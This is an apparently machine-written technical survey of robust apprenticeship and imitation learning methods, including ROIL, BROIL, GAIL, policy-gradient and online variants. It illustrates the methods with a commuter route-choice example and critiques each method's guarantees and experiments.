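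Suppose that traffic makes the safety and speed of each route vary from day to day around the averages used so far. An expert who mixes A and B equally has true averages of (0.6, 0.6), but an estimate from a few good days might be (0.65, 0.65). Safety and speed add up to at most 1.2 for any mixture of routes, but they add up to 1.3 in the estimate, so the best worst margin is (1.2 − 1.3)/2 = −0.05. The apprentice still mixes A and B equally, as the expert does, so the error changes the reported game value but not the policy.

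The policy changes when the errors differ between features, as with the earlier estimate of (0.52, 0.48) for route C. For a general estimate of (0.5 + e₁, 0.5 + e₂), LPAL reports a margin of

0.1 − (e₁ + e₂)/2

while the apprentice's true margins are 0.1 + (e₁ − e₂)/2 on safety and 0.1 − (e₁ − e₂)/2 on speed. With larger errors, the apprentice can fall behind the expert. For an estimate of (0.65, 0.35), it takes A three days out of four, averages (0.75, 0.45) and trails the expert on speed by 0.05. Safety looked hard to match only because the recorded days were unusually safe, and the apprentice gave up speed to keep pace with them.

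Noise also makes the expert look harder to beat on average. By LPAL's dual, the reported value is the minimum over w of max_π w·μ(π) − w·μ̂_E. For each w, this expression is linear in μ̂_E, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. By Jensen's inequality, if μ̂_E is unbiased, the reported value is on average no higher than v*. For instance, if the expert always takes A, v* is 0. Estimating safety at 0.88 instead of 0.9 gives a reported value of 0.01, but estimating it at 0.92 gives −0.02.

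This effect grows with the number of features, because the feature with the worst margin tends to be the one with the largest overestimate. Among 100 features with independent, normally distributed errors, the largest overestimate is typically about 2.5 standard deviations.

Rare events cause particular trouble. Suppose an expert driver crashes in one run out of 20 and the designer records five runs. The recordings have a 77% chance of containing no crash, in which case the apprentice must avoid every crash to match the estimated crash rate, however much this slows it down. They have a 20% chance of containing exactly one, in which case an apprentice could crash four times as often as the expert and still appear to match.

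### Demonstrations from the wrong states

Collecting more demonstrations reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if the recordings systematically misrepresent where the expert spends time. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways this can happen. The expert may start from different states than the apprentice will, or may concentrate on the hardest situations to teach them. The data may also be separate answers to "what would you do here?" instead of complete runs. Statisticians call such a mismatch covariate shift.

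Doko and colleagues prove that LPAL and GAIL can fail to recover the expert's policy even when the demonstrations cover every state. Their proof uses a two-state example. The agent that can stay at home or leave for good, now with γ = 0.9, gives a similar example. The expert always stays. The designer asks the expert for one action in each state, so the estimate splits the ten discounted visits equally between home and the absorbing state.

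| | Home, stay | Home, leave | Absorbing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's true visits | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate from one answer per state | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| LPAL's policy | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

With one feature of unknown sign per state-action pair, LPAL minimizes the largest difference from the estimate, which it can reduce only to 0.5, by mixing "always stay" and "leave at once" equally. If staying gives a reward of 1 per step and everything else gives 0, the apprentice earns 5 and the expert 10, although the expert plainly said to stay. Asking the same two questions a thousand times would not change the estimate. A learner that copied the recorded actions would get the policy right.

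Doko and colleagues drop LPAL's requirement of nonnegative weights, a difference that generally matters, although they call it superficial. In this example, though, knowing the signs of the weights doesn't help. The apprentice would stay about 47% of the time, and the game value would be −0.26, from which the designer could at least tell that there is a problem.

### Planning against every plausible expert

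ROIL, short for Robust Offline Imitation Learning, uses the expert's actions but not the frequencies of the states in the data. Let Π(D) be the set of policies that always take the recorded action in every recorded state. Any of them could be the expert's, so ROIL looks for the one with the smallest worst-case loss to the others:

min_{π∈Π(D)} max_{π_e∈Π(D)} max_w [ w·μ(π_e) − w·μ(π) ]

The weights may have either sign, and their absolute values sum to at most 1. The problem looks difficult because the adversary now chooses both an expert and a reward. As with regret, however, the largest loss occurs when all the weight is on one feature, here with a plus or minus sign. That reduces the problem to three steps:

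1. Add to the flow constraints the requirement that x(s, a) = 0 for every action a the expert did not take in a recorded state s. The points that remain are exactly the occupancy measures of plausible experts.
2. Find the highest total u_i and the lowest total l_i that a plausible expert can have on each feature. This takes 2k planning problems.
3. Solve one linear program for the plausible policy that minimizes the largest of all the gaps u_i − μ_i(π) and μ_i(π) − l_i.

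The apprentice therefore aims for the middle of the plausible range on every feature at once. This target is the Chebyshev center of the set of plausible experts, the point whose distance to the farthest point in the set is smallest. Doko and colleagues note that finding this center is NP-hard for several common distances, but not for the largest-coordinate distance used here.

When the data cover every state, only one policy is plausible, and ROIL returns it. In the home example, that policy is "always stay". The proof shows convergence to the expert's policy, which is optimal only if the expert is, though Doko and colleagues claim convergence to "the optimal policy" on a poster.

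Ignoring frequencies also discards useful evidence. In Doko and colleagues' second example, the agent's first action takes it to either a good state with a reward of 1 per step or a bad one with a reward of −1, and the agent stays there. The expert chooses the good state, but the recordings show only what the expert does after arriving. ROIL has no recorded action for the starting state, so it picks each action with probability 1/2. With γ = 0.9, it earns 0 on average, while the expert earns 9. LPAL could infer the right first action from how often the good state appears in the data.

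If the designer partly trusts the frequencies, ROIL can keep only plausible experts whose feature totals are within ε of the estimate. The apprentice then loses at most ε plus the estimation error relative to the true expert. Setting ε equal to that error makes this bound twice the error, the same as LPAL's guarantee.

### ROIL's tests and its assumptions

Doko and colleagues tested ROIL on a 40 by 40 grid with colored cells as features. They drew the reward weights at random and used an optimal policy as the expert. In one test, the data came from the expert's trajectories. In the other, the states came from an agent that moved at random, and the expert supplied only the actions. The datasets had up to 10,000 state-action pairs, and each result averages ten runs.

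LPAL did very well on the expert's trajectories. It did poorly on the randomly visited states because more data did not necessarily improve its estimate. ROIL worked well in both tests, although it could be quite conservative with little data. The variant ROIL-P, which discards rewards under which the expert appears to perform poorly, improved performance significantly.

The largest datasets are an easy test. If the states were sampled uniformly at random, 10,000 of them would miss only about three of the grid's 1,600 cells, so copying the recorded actions would be almost enough. With 1,000 pairs, over half of the cells would be missed, so planning matters more.

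ROIL-P also brings back some of the reliance on estimated frequencies that ROIL was meant to avoid, because it uses them to judge whether the expert looks poor. In the experiments, it samples reward weights and keeps the 10% under which the estimated frequencies come closest to optimal. The true weights may not be among these, so ROIL-P loses the worst-case guarantee over all allowed rewards.

The basic version of ROIL assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, though not that the expert is good. The commuter who takes A three days out of four and C on the fourth violates this assumption. Doko and colleagues describe an extension for such experts that keeps action probabilities close to the observed ones. The 2007 game needs only the expert's feature totals, so it works without the expert's actions and doesn't require the expert to be consistent.

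ROIL's apprentice also has to repeat the expert's action in every recorded state, including the mistakes. Given a full record of the "bad" driver in Syed and Schapire's simulator, it would crash just as often, whereas MWAL stopped crashing altogether. A designer who knows the signs could remove this restriction by letting the apprentice choose any policy and maximize

min_i [ μ_i(π) − u_i ]

where u_i is still the highest total among plausible experts. A positive result would mean that the apprentice beats every plausible expert on every feature. If the data show the commuter taking C at the fork, then u = (0.5, 0.5) per step and the apprentice again mixes A and B equally.

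### Weighing rewards by their plausibility

Brown and colleagues call their alternative to worst-case planning Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL). When there are demonstrations, it gets its distribution over rewards from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from a prior and assumes that the expert chooses action a in state s with probability

exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

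Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. β now measures confidence in the expert, and a large β means the expert rarely chooses an action whose value is far below the best available.

Suppose a commuter takes A once, and the designer wants to compare "only safety matters" with "only speed matters". With values per step and β = 10, the observation multiplies the odds in favor of safety by e⁶, or about 403. With β = 1, it multiplies them by only 1.8. The more the designer trusts the expert, and so the higher β is, the stronger the evidence from a single choice. If this commuter cares only about speed and took A by mistake, the high β shifts the odds strongly toward the wrong hypothesis.

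BROIL then maximizes a weighted combination of two quantities:

λ × (average performance) + (1 − λ) × (average performance over the worst share τ of rewards)

The second quantity is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For performance X it equals

max_σ [ σ − (1/τ) E max(0, σ − X) ]

Raising σ by a small amount increases the objective by that amount through the first term and decreases it by P(X < σ)/τ times that amount through the second, so the best σ separates the worst fraction τ of outcomes from the rest. With sampled rewards, the problem becomes a linear program with LPAL's flow constraints, the variable σ, and one shortfall variable for each sample. Performance X can be either the apprentice's value or its margin over the expert.

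Suppose the expert is on C, and the designer gives a probability of 0.9 to "only safety matters" and 0.1 to "only speed matters". If τ = 0.1 and performance is measured by the margin, the apprentice mixes A and B equally when λ is below 5/9 and always takes A when λ is above 5/9. With λ = 0 and a small enough τ, only the worst sampled reward counts. The problem is then the same as the margin game if the sampled rewards have nonnegative weights and include, for each feature, a reward that depends on that feature alone.

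Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL without demonstrations, on the problem of when a factory should replace the parts of an aging machine. Neglecting an old machine is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. The policy never replaced parts when λ was 1, but when λ was 0 it sometimes replaced them in the second and third of four stages of aging and always in the fourth.

"Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning" compares BROIL with LPAL on the small grid with red and white cells, using 2,000 sampled rewards and τ = 0.05. When BROIL measured the margin over the demonstrator, it avoided red cells for small λ and took a shortcut through them for large λ. When it measured absolute value, even the λ = 0 policy crossed one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and a longer route has more of them. The margin version had better average and tail performance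 than LPAL.

That comparison favors BROIL. Brown and colleagues designed the grid to show BROIL's benefits, and they scored every method on the distribution of rewards that BROIL optimizes, a distribution LPAL doesn't use. Their version of LPAL also had no information about the signs. The result shows that the distribution helps when it is right, but not what happens when the prior or β is wrong.

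Brown and colleagues also object that LPAL needs a very accurate estimate of the expert's totals, and that it guards against rewards that completely contradict the demonstrations. Both points are fair, but the margin version of BROIL uses the same estimate. The estimate is a constant in the average, so it doesn't affect the policy when λ = 1, but it can determine which rewards count as the worst in the tail. The distribution over rewards is less sensitive to covariate shift, because the formula above takes each recorded state as given and measures only how likely the expert's action was.

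*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) allows distributions over rewards learned from demonstrations, from people's preferences between demonstrations, or from a proxy reward that a designer has written down.

### Adding a guess about the costs

A designer who can't supply a whole distribution may still have a rough guess at the reward, which is what Junca and Leiva's method uses. Written with reward weights instead of costs, and with ŵ for the guess, their problem is

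min_w { max_π [ w·μ(π) − w·μ_E ] + α‖w − ŵ‖² }

The adversary may still choose any allowed weights but incurs a penalty for moving away from the guess. With α = 0 there is no penalty, and the game is the same as the original.

Suppose the expert takes C and the guess is (0.9, 0.1). With α = 0.15, the apprentice takes A on 70% of days instead of 50%, so its margins become 0.22 on safety and −0.02 on speed. Once α reaches 0.375, it takes A every day. The guess therefore weakens the guarantee, but only to a limited extent. For every w, the apprentice's margin plus the fee is at least the value of the new game, which is at least v*. Hence, if w is the true weight vector,

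V(π_A) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − α‖w − ŵ‖²

A good guess costs little in the worst case, and a bad one costs at most α times its squared distance from the truth.

Junca and Leiva let every state-action pair have its own cost between −1 and 1. Because the signs of the costs are unknown, an exact solution with α = 0 has to match how often the expert visits each pair, so any improvement on the expert should come from the guess at the costs. In an experiment with a shop that orders stock, they gave the method the true costs as its guess and varied α from 0 to 0.5. The learned costs moved closer to the true ones as α rose. The learned policy outperformed the expert, who understocked, at every α tested, but its performance hardly depended on α. The improvement near α = 0 is surprising, and some of the improvement may come from the approximate algorithm they used rather than from the guess.

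Junca and Leiva also tested bad guesses by pairing an optimal expert with guesses that were off by up to 100% in each cost. The learned costs moved further from the truth as the errors grew, so even perfect demonstrations did not fully correct the guess. They insist that the guess come from outside information such as market prices, because a guess based on the demonstrations would add no new information. They leave open how to choose α.

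The method addresses the expert's mistakes more than a shortage of data. Each iteration draws a new state-action pair from the expert, and the main stock experiment averages 1,000 runs of 10,000 iterations, or ten million draws in total.

### What a near-optimal expert adds

ROIL-P, BROIL with a large β, and Huang and colleagues' method all learn more from scarce data by assuming that the expert is good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* makes this assumption adjustable by requiring an upper bound on each demonstrator's regret. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. For example, with only the commuter who takes C with a tolerance of 0.2, the lower limit on safety's weight is 1/3. Adding a second commuter, who takes A with a tolerance of 0.1, raises it to 5/12.

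The paper proves that the remaining rewards are nearly right if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to the best policy and the stated tolerances are small. Another result requires varied demonstrators but no near-optimal one. However, it requires the stated tolerances to nearly equal the demonstrators' regret under certain rewards, so the designer must know quite precisely how bad each demonstrator is. If a tolerance is too small, the method may rule out the true reward.

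When μ_E is exact, a bound on the expert's regret does not raise the guaranteed margin over that expert. The adversary's optimal weights minimize the expert's regret, so a bound that excludes them excludes all other weights too. For the commuter on C, equal weights remain possible unless the tolerance rules out every reward, so v* stays at 0.1.

The bound helps when the totals are inaccurate. Suppose the expert always takes A and the estimate is (0.85, 0.35) instead of (0.9, 0.3). An apprentice playing the margin game takes B one day in twelve and loses 0.05 in safety. If the designer instead knows that the expert is optimal and has seen the expert choose A at the fork, safety must have at least half the weight. Route A is then best under every remaining reward, so the error in the totals no longer matters. However, the apprentice can't correct an expert who was wrong to take A. The 2007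 game can't either, but it can still improve on the commuter who takes C.

Huang and colleagues' method lets the apprentice carry the remaining rewards over to a new environment, but those rewards must then be limited in size. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which, without a limit, some reward consistent with the expert makes any chosen policy's loss in the new environment arbitrarily large. Syed and Schapire's game prevents this by requiring the weights to sum to 1.

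*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method meant to outperform the expert without knowing the signs of the reward weights. Its worst-case objective includes a bonus for uncertainty, so the expert's own policy is no longer optimal under that objective. In its theory, the paper conjectures that the bonus leads to higher true reward but does not prove it.

There is a limit to how much better statistical analysis can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a min-max method with an entropy term, the squared error in the learned reward parameters falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The error itself therefore falls as 1/√n, the same rate Hoeffding's inequality gives for the expert's feature totals.

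Choosing the demonstrations carefully may save more. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies which starting states the apprentice should ask the expert to demonstrate from to reduce the apprentice's regret. On Brown and colleagues' grid, one run from the top right corner would show whether the expert crosses the red cells. But these demonstrations are deliberately unrepresentative, so if a designer averaged their feature totals and gave the result to MWAL or LPAL, the algorithm would compare the apprentice with a biased estimate of the expert's average feature totals.

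## Unknown dynamics and state spaces too large to enumerate

Even when the expert's totals are known exactly, LPAL needs every transition probability and a variable for every state-action pair, while MWAL needs a planner and a way to evaluate policies. MWAL's planner can use a simulator instead of the transition probabilities, but it must then learn a new policy in every round, and the guarantee weakens if any of those policies is worse than optimal. In the highway problem with 778 million arrangements of traffic, the designer cannot list the states or plan exactly.

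Errors in an estimated model add up quickly. If the estimated next-state probabilities for every state-action pair are off by a total of η, the computed total of a feature between −1 and 1 can be off by as much as γη/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, this error can reach 0.9, or 0.09 per step, which is nearly as large as the 0.1 that the apprentice gains over the commuter on route C.

### A cautious model from the expert's own data

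Syed and Schapire sketched a remedy in 2007. If the demonstrations record actions as well as states, the apprentice can use them to estimate the transition probabilities of the state-action pairs that the expert visits often. It assumes that every other pair leads to a dead state, which no action can leave, and plays the game in this modified model.

The modified model is safe to plan with if nothing in the real environment is worse than the dead state. This is true if every feature has its lowest value there, −1, because the reward is then −1 per step for any allowed weights. Let v_Z be the best worst-case margin over the expert's true totals that the apprentice can reach in the modified model. Errors in the estimated probabilities aside, the apprentice's true value is at least its value in the modified model, so

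V(π_A) ≥ V(π_E) + v_Z

The margin v_Z can't be far below zero either. If p is the probability that the expert ever takes an excluded action during a run, an apprentice that copies the expert loses at most 2p/(1 − γ) in the modified model. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.01, this bound is 0.2, or 0.02 per step.

The same pessimism limits how far the apprentice can improve on the expert. If the commuter always takes C, the recordings contain no trips on A or B, so both routes lead to the dead state. The apprentice then has to copy the expert, so v_Z is 0 instead of 0.1. For the commuter who takes A three days out of four and C on the fourth, the maximin policy takes route B one day in eight, but that expert never takes B.

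The apprentice can still improve on an expert whose habits are varied. A commuter who takes the three routes equally often averages about (0.567, 0.567), and the apprentice can gain 0.033 on both features by dropping C and mixing A and B equally. But it can only recombine actions the expert often takes. In Syed and Schapire's simulator, MWAL's policy for the "bad" driver drove at medium speed. The cautious model would have excluded that policy because this driver never drove at that speed.

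Lowering the threshold for "often" admits more actions, but the added actions have less accurate estimates. After 100 visits to a state-action pair with two equally likely next states, each estimated probability has a standard error of 0.05. Reducing that error to 0.005 takes 10,000 visits.

### Policy gradients in place of planning

Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, did without both the planner and the list of states. Their policy π_z is a function with adjustable parameters z, such as a neural network, that takes in observations and returns action probabilities. They minimize costs, but with rewards in place of costs the objective is the same game:

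max_z min_w [ w·μ(π_z) − w·μ̂_E ]

The simpler of their two algorithms, IM-REINFORCE, repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and estimate its feature totals.
2. Find the worst weights for this policy. With known signs, all the weight goes on the feature with the lowest margin. If w may be any vector of length at most 1, it points from the policy's totals toward the expert's.
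3. Adjust z slightly in the direction that most increases the policy's value under those weights.

Step 3 can hold the weights fixed because, when the worst weights are unique, a small change in z has no first-order effect on the worst-case margin through the weights. The direction comes from the policy gradient,

∇_z V(π_z) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇_z log π_z(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where Q(s, a) is now the value of taking action a in state s and then following π_z. The transition probabilities do not appear in this formula. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the transition terms vanish from the derivative because they don't depend on z. The apprentice can estimate Q by adding up the discounted rewards that followed each recorded action.

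Here the apprentice changes its policy gradually and the adversary gives a best response, the reverse of MWAL. In the route example with the expert taking C, suppose the apprentice takes A with probability p and B otherwise. Its margins are 0.6p − 0.2 on safety and 0.4 − 0.6p on speed. When p is below 1/2, the adversary puts all its weight on safety, and the gradient raises p. When p is above 1/2, the adversary switches to speed, and the gradient lowers p. The apprentice therefore settles near the maximin mixture, with swings as large as its gradient steps.

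The gradient estimates in IM-REINFORCE are very noisy, so learning is slow and can diverge if the steps are too large. The second algorithm, IM-TRPO, adapts trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits the average relative entropy between the old and new action probabilities. IM-TRPO also recomputes the worst weights while it searches for the new policy. Suppose p is 0.3 and the limit allows any value up to 0.6. With the weight fixed on safety, the apprentice would move to 0.6 and have a worst margin of 0.04. Recomputing the weights makes it stop at 0.5, where the worst margin is 0.1.

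Ho and colleagues' method avoids planning but guarantees only a local optimum, because LPAL's objective is concave in the occupancy measure but generally not in z. The form of the policy can also exclude the maximin policy. In their continuous environments, the network sets the center of a normal distribution over actions. If the best policy turns sharply left or sharply right with equal probability, a normal distribution centered between the two makes driving straight ahead the most likely action.

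### How the policy-gradient methods performed

On grids of 64 by 64 cells, IM-REINFORCE with known signs reached at least 98% of the performance of LPAL's policies. On a grid of 65,536 cells, it took about 4 minutes, while LPAL averaged 10. Ho and colleagues computed the gradients in these tests exactly, using value iteration, which requires the transition probabilities, so the tests show that the local optima were good but not how well the method learns from samples.

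The larger tests did use samples. In one, an agent with up to 102 observations had to catch or avoid moving targets. The cost of IM-TRPO's policies exceeded the expert's by between 2.4 and 4.5, while the excess for IM-REINFORCE reached 228. In another test, with three styles of highway driving, the apprentice received 610 numbers from simulated range sensors instead of the full state.

| Style | Human's average speed (km/h) | IM-TRPO's average speed (km/h) | Human's seconds behind | IM-TRPO's seconds behind | Human's seconds in front | IM-TRPO's seconds in front |
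|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 158.2 | 147.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| **Evasive** | 149.5 | 110.4 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| **Tailgating** | 115.3 | 97.6 | 99.5 | 71.4 | 7.0 | 12.3 |

Ho and colleagues consider the learned driving close to the human driving in both character and numbers. This overstates the match for the evasive style, in which the apprentice drove 39 km/h slower than the human. An older method that had access to the full state and a model of the car averaged 150.1 km/h in that style.

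All the large tests allowed weights of either sign, so the apprentice was trying to match the expert. Only the grid test used known signs, and its expert was already optimal for the true costs. So none of these experiments could show an apprentice outperforming its expert.

### A discriminator in place of weighted features

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) also replaced the list of features. They objected to MWAL and LPAL because a policy can beat the expert on every listed feature and still behave quite unlike the expert if the list doesn't explain the expert's behavior. Matching the expert's visits to every state-action pair would avoid this, but it is impractical in a large environment because most pairs never appear in the demonstrations, and an exact match would keep the apprentice from visiting them.

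GAIL, the method in that paper, trains a second neural network, the discriminator. Given a state-action pair, it outputs D(s, a), the estimated probability that the pair came from the apprentice instead of the expert. The objective is

min_π max_D { E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_{π_E}[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π) }

where the expectations are discounted sums over a run, H(π) measures the randomness of the policy's actions, and λ sets how much that randomness counts. The algorithm alternates between two updates. It takes a gradient step that makes the discriminator better at telling the two sources apart, and then a TRPO step that improves the policy with −log D(s, a) as the reward. Pairs that look like the expert's have a low D and so a high reward.

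For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is D = x_π/(x_π + x_E), where x_π and x_E are the apprentice's and expert's occupancy measures. Substituting this into the objective gives, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between x_π and x_E, which is zero only when they are equal. With λ = 0 and exact optimization, GAIL's apprentice therefore reproduces the expert exactly.

In the commuter example, suppose the expert always takes C and the apprentice starts by taking A, B and C equally often. Only the apprentice's runs include A and B, so D approaches 1 on those routes and the reward approaches 0. On C, D is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 1/4, so the reward is about 1.39. GAIL therefore pushes the apprentice toward C, even though an equal mixture of A and B is safer and faster than C. The discriminator is trained to detect any difference from the expert, including improvements, so the objective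 does not use the designer's knowledge of the signs.

MWAL's apprentice can beat this commuter because the reward is a weighted sum of a few features and the signs of the weights are known. Known signs alone would not be enough. If the adversary could choose any reward, linear or not, that never falls when safety or speed rises, copying C would be the only policy that never does worse than the expert. The adversary could give a reward of 1 for every step with safety of at least 0.4, which penalizes B, or do the same with speed, which penalizes A.

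On nine simulated control tasks, Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioral cloning, which copies recorded actions by supervised learning, and with two versions of IM-TRPO. One version matched features and the other used nonnegative weights, as in Syed and Schapire's game. On three classic tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, both versions mostly came close to the expert, but GAIL did better. On the harder tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated four-legged "ant", both versions of IM-TRPO did worse than acting at random. Behavioral cloning needed less data than GAIL on a reaching task but never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance on a simulated humanoid, where GAIL equaled the expert.

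These results are strong evidence that GAIL imitates well. They are weaker evidence about the game with known signs, because that game depends on carefully designed features and because the experts were trained by reinforcement learning on the true costs, which may have left little to improve. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the experts did. It still estimates the expert's visits from data, so ROIL's criticism about unrepresentative recordings applies to it.

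### Solving the occupancy program by sampling

The policy-gradient methods scaled well, but in 2021 Kamoutsi and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether such methods with neural networks find the optimal policy, or converge at all, when the dynamics are nonlinear. They returned to LPAL's linear program and made it smaller.

Their starting point is the expression from which one derives LPAL's dual. When the weights sum to 1, the variable B drops out, and what remains is

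Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) [ w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} θ(s, a, s′) u(s′) − u(s) ] + Σ_s α(s) u(s) − w·μ̂_E

The apprentice chooses the visits x to maximize this, while the adversary chooses the reward weights w and the numbers u(s) to minimize it. The u(s) enforce the flow constraints. If x assigns a state more visits than the transitions can supply, the adversary can lower the total by raising u(s), so the apprentice does better by assigning fewer.

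Both x and u have an entry for every state or pair. Kamoutsi and colleagues restrict x to mixtures of a modest number n of given distributions over state-action pairs, and u to weighted sums of a modest number of given functions. The unknowns are then the mixing probabilities, the coefficients of u and the reward weights. Every sum above is an expectation, so random draws can estimate it. Each iteration draws state-action pairs from the given distributions, asks a simulator for the next states and makes three small changes:

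1. A multiplicative update of the mixing probabilities, which favors distributions whose pairs are worth more than u predicted.
2. A gradient step on the coefficients of u, followed by a projection that keeps them bounded.
3. A multiplicative update of the reward weights, as in MWAL, toward features on which the apprentice trails the expert.

At the end, the algorithm averages the mixing probabilities, computes x and converts it to a stationary policy as LPAL does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy satisfies

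(1 − γ)[ V(π_A) − V(π_E) − v* ] ≥ −ε − ε_approx

The weights are nonnegative, so the apprentice can still exceed the expert by up to v*. For ten features, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 per step, the theorem requires about 5,300 demonstrations, slightly more than LPAL's 4,800. The number of iterations does not depend on the number of states, but it grows as n/((1 − γ)²ε²) when ε is small. With n = 100, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is one million before any constant factors.

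ε_approx measures how well the chosen distributions and functions can represent the solution, and it can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. The bound on it multiplies the distance between the best available x and the true solution by at least 4/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.01 can therefore allow a loss of 0.4 per step. Unless the functions satisfy a further technical condition, they must also represent the values of policies that the designer doesn't know in advance.

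Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest taking the distributions from heuristic policies or from several suboptimal experts that are easy to obtain. If the commuter's designer supplied the visits of A, B and C, the method could find the equal mixture of A and B. If the designer supplied only those of C and D = (0.9, 0.1), the method could not find that mixture, much as the cautious model of 2007 could not use routes the expert never took.

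The simulator must also accept any state-action pair as a starting point. This is easy in software, but a real car can't simply be placed in the middle of a skid. The paper tests the method only on a simple problem small enough to write out as a table.

Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2022), in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, treated the case in which the weights may have either sign and each lies between −1 and 1. The adversary can then penalize every difference at once, so the apprentice minimizes the sum Σᵢ |μ_i(π) − μ_E,i| and can no longer gain a guaranteed margin. The method turns the constraints into penalties:

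Σᵢ |μ_i(x) − μ̂_E,i| + (1/ε)(total of the negative entries of x) + (1/ε)(total violation of the flow equations)

It again searches only among weighted sums of a few chosen vectors. Each update draws one state-action pair and one state at random, uses them to estimate the gradient of this loss, and steps against the gradient. The main theorem bounds how much farther from the expert the final policy can be than any other candidate. The bound is the sum of an error proportional to ε and a multiple of the candidate's constraint violations. That multiple grows as 1/ε, so a smaller ε also requires chosen vectors that satisfy the flow constraints more closely.

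This method doesn't solve the problem of unknown dynamics, because for each state it draws, it needs the probability of reaching that state from every state-action pair, which is a column of the transition matrix. The theorem understates the number of demonstrations needed, because it divides by 1 − γ instead of the (1 − γ)² that follows from Hoeffding's inequality. With γ = 0.9, the correct number is ten times as large. The paper contains no experiments.

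### Learning while acting

Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, measured how the apprentice performs during learning as well as at the end. A self-driving car that learns on real roads incurs the cost of its mistakes immediately. Their setting has K episodes of H steps each, N recorded runs of the expert, and an unknown cost c between 0 and 1 for every step, state and action. The objective is to keep the apprentice's regret relative to the expert small:

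max_c Σ_k [ cost of π_k under c − cost of π_E under c ]

Both players use mirror descent, the family of gradual updates that includes MWAL's rule. After each episode, the algorithm, OAL, updates its estimates of the transitions and then changes the policy and the costs:

π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(−η Q_k(s, a))

c_{k+1}(s, a) = c_k(s, a) + η′( d_k(s, a) − d̂_E(s, a) ), clipped to lie between 0 and 1

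Here Q_k is the estimated future cost of an action, η and η′ are step sizes, and d_k and d̂_E are the estimated visits of the apprentice and the expert. The formulas omit the index for the step within the episode. The first line applies a multiplicative update to the actions in each state. The second raises the cost of state-action pairs that the apprentice visits more often than the expert does. Neither line requires planning, so an episode takes far less computation than a round of MWAL.

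Before computing Q_k, the algorithm subtracts a bonus from the cost of every pair that it has rarely tried, which encourages the apprentice to explore. Shani and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to constant and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

√(H⁴S²AK) + √(H³SAK²/N)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The proof bounds the regret by the sum of the two players' own regrets and an error for the limited demonstrations. Per episode, the first term shrinks as K grows, but the second stays at √(H³SA/N) however long the apprentice practices. With 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, it takes 400,000 demonstrations to bring the second term down to 1, when an episode can cost at most 10.

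In this theorem, the apprentice can only match the expert, even though it knows that costs are never negative. Every policy makes exactly H visits to state-action pairs per episode, so visiting one pair less often means visiting another more often, and the adversary can put the cost on the second pair. The same is true in Abbeel and Ng's grid with one feature per region.

A version with a short list of k oriented features would restore the advantage. The adversary would update k reward weights, and the general result on pairs of online learners would give an average margin of at least v* minus the sum of the players' average regrets and the estimation error. That error would also depend on k only through ln k. The theorem of Shani and colleagues does not cover this version.

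Shani and colleagues also built a version with neural networks and compared it with GAIL on simulated robots, using ten expert runs per task. Their version trains on the difference in cost between the apprentice and the expert instead of a discriminator's classification loss. One variant used costs linear in the state features, and the other used a neural network for the costs. Their results section reports that both outperformed GAIL, though their introduction calls the method only "comparable to GAIL". They attribute GAIL's poor performance on the humanoid to its having less data and practice than Ho and Ermon gave it.

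The linear costs did almost as well as the neural ones. This weakens Ho and Ermon's case against linear costs, since a linear cost that doesn't match the true cost can still lead to a good policy. It also makes known signs look more practical at scale, because people can agree on the signs of feature weights, unlike those of the weights inside a neural network.

### Whether the apprentice should explore

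An apprentice that only has to do as well as the expert may still need to try unfamiliar actions. Shani and colleagues discuss a 2005 result by Abbeel and Ng, in which an apprentice that can observe the true costs needs no encouragement to explore if it has on the order of 1/ε³ demonstrations, enough to estimate the transitions wherever the expert goes. With fewer demonstrations, the apprentice may end up in states that the data don't cover and have to find its way back.

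To test this, they ran OAL with and without the exploration bonus on a small problem, using 400 random seeds for each number of demonstrations. The bonus lowered regret every time, even when the algorithm started from a model estimated from the expert's runs. Starting the policy from behavioral cloning also reduced regret, and with many demonstrations, cloning alone was enough.

OAL thus treats an unfamiliar action as possibly good, while the 2007 sketch treats it as fatal. In a simulator, optimism uses up only computing time, and an apprentice with oriented features could discover that mixing A and B beats the expert's route C. On a real road, the apprentice has to drive the unfamiliar route to find out how safe it is. The regret bound limits only the total loss over such trips, so it does not rule out a disastrous one.
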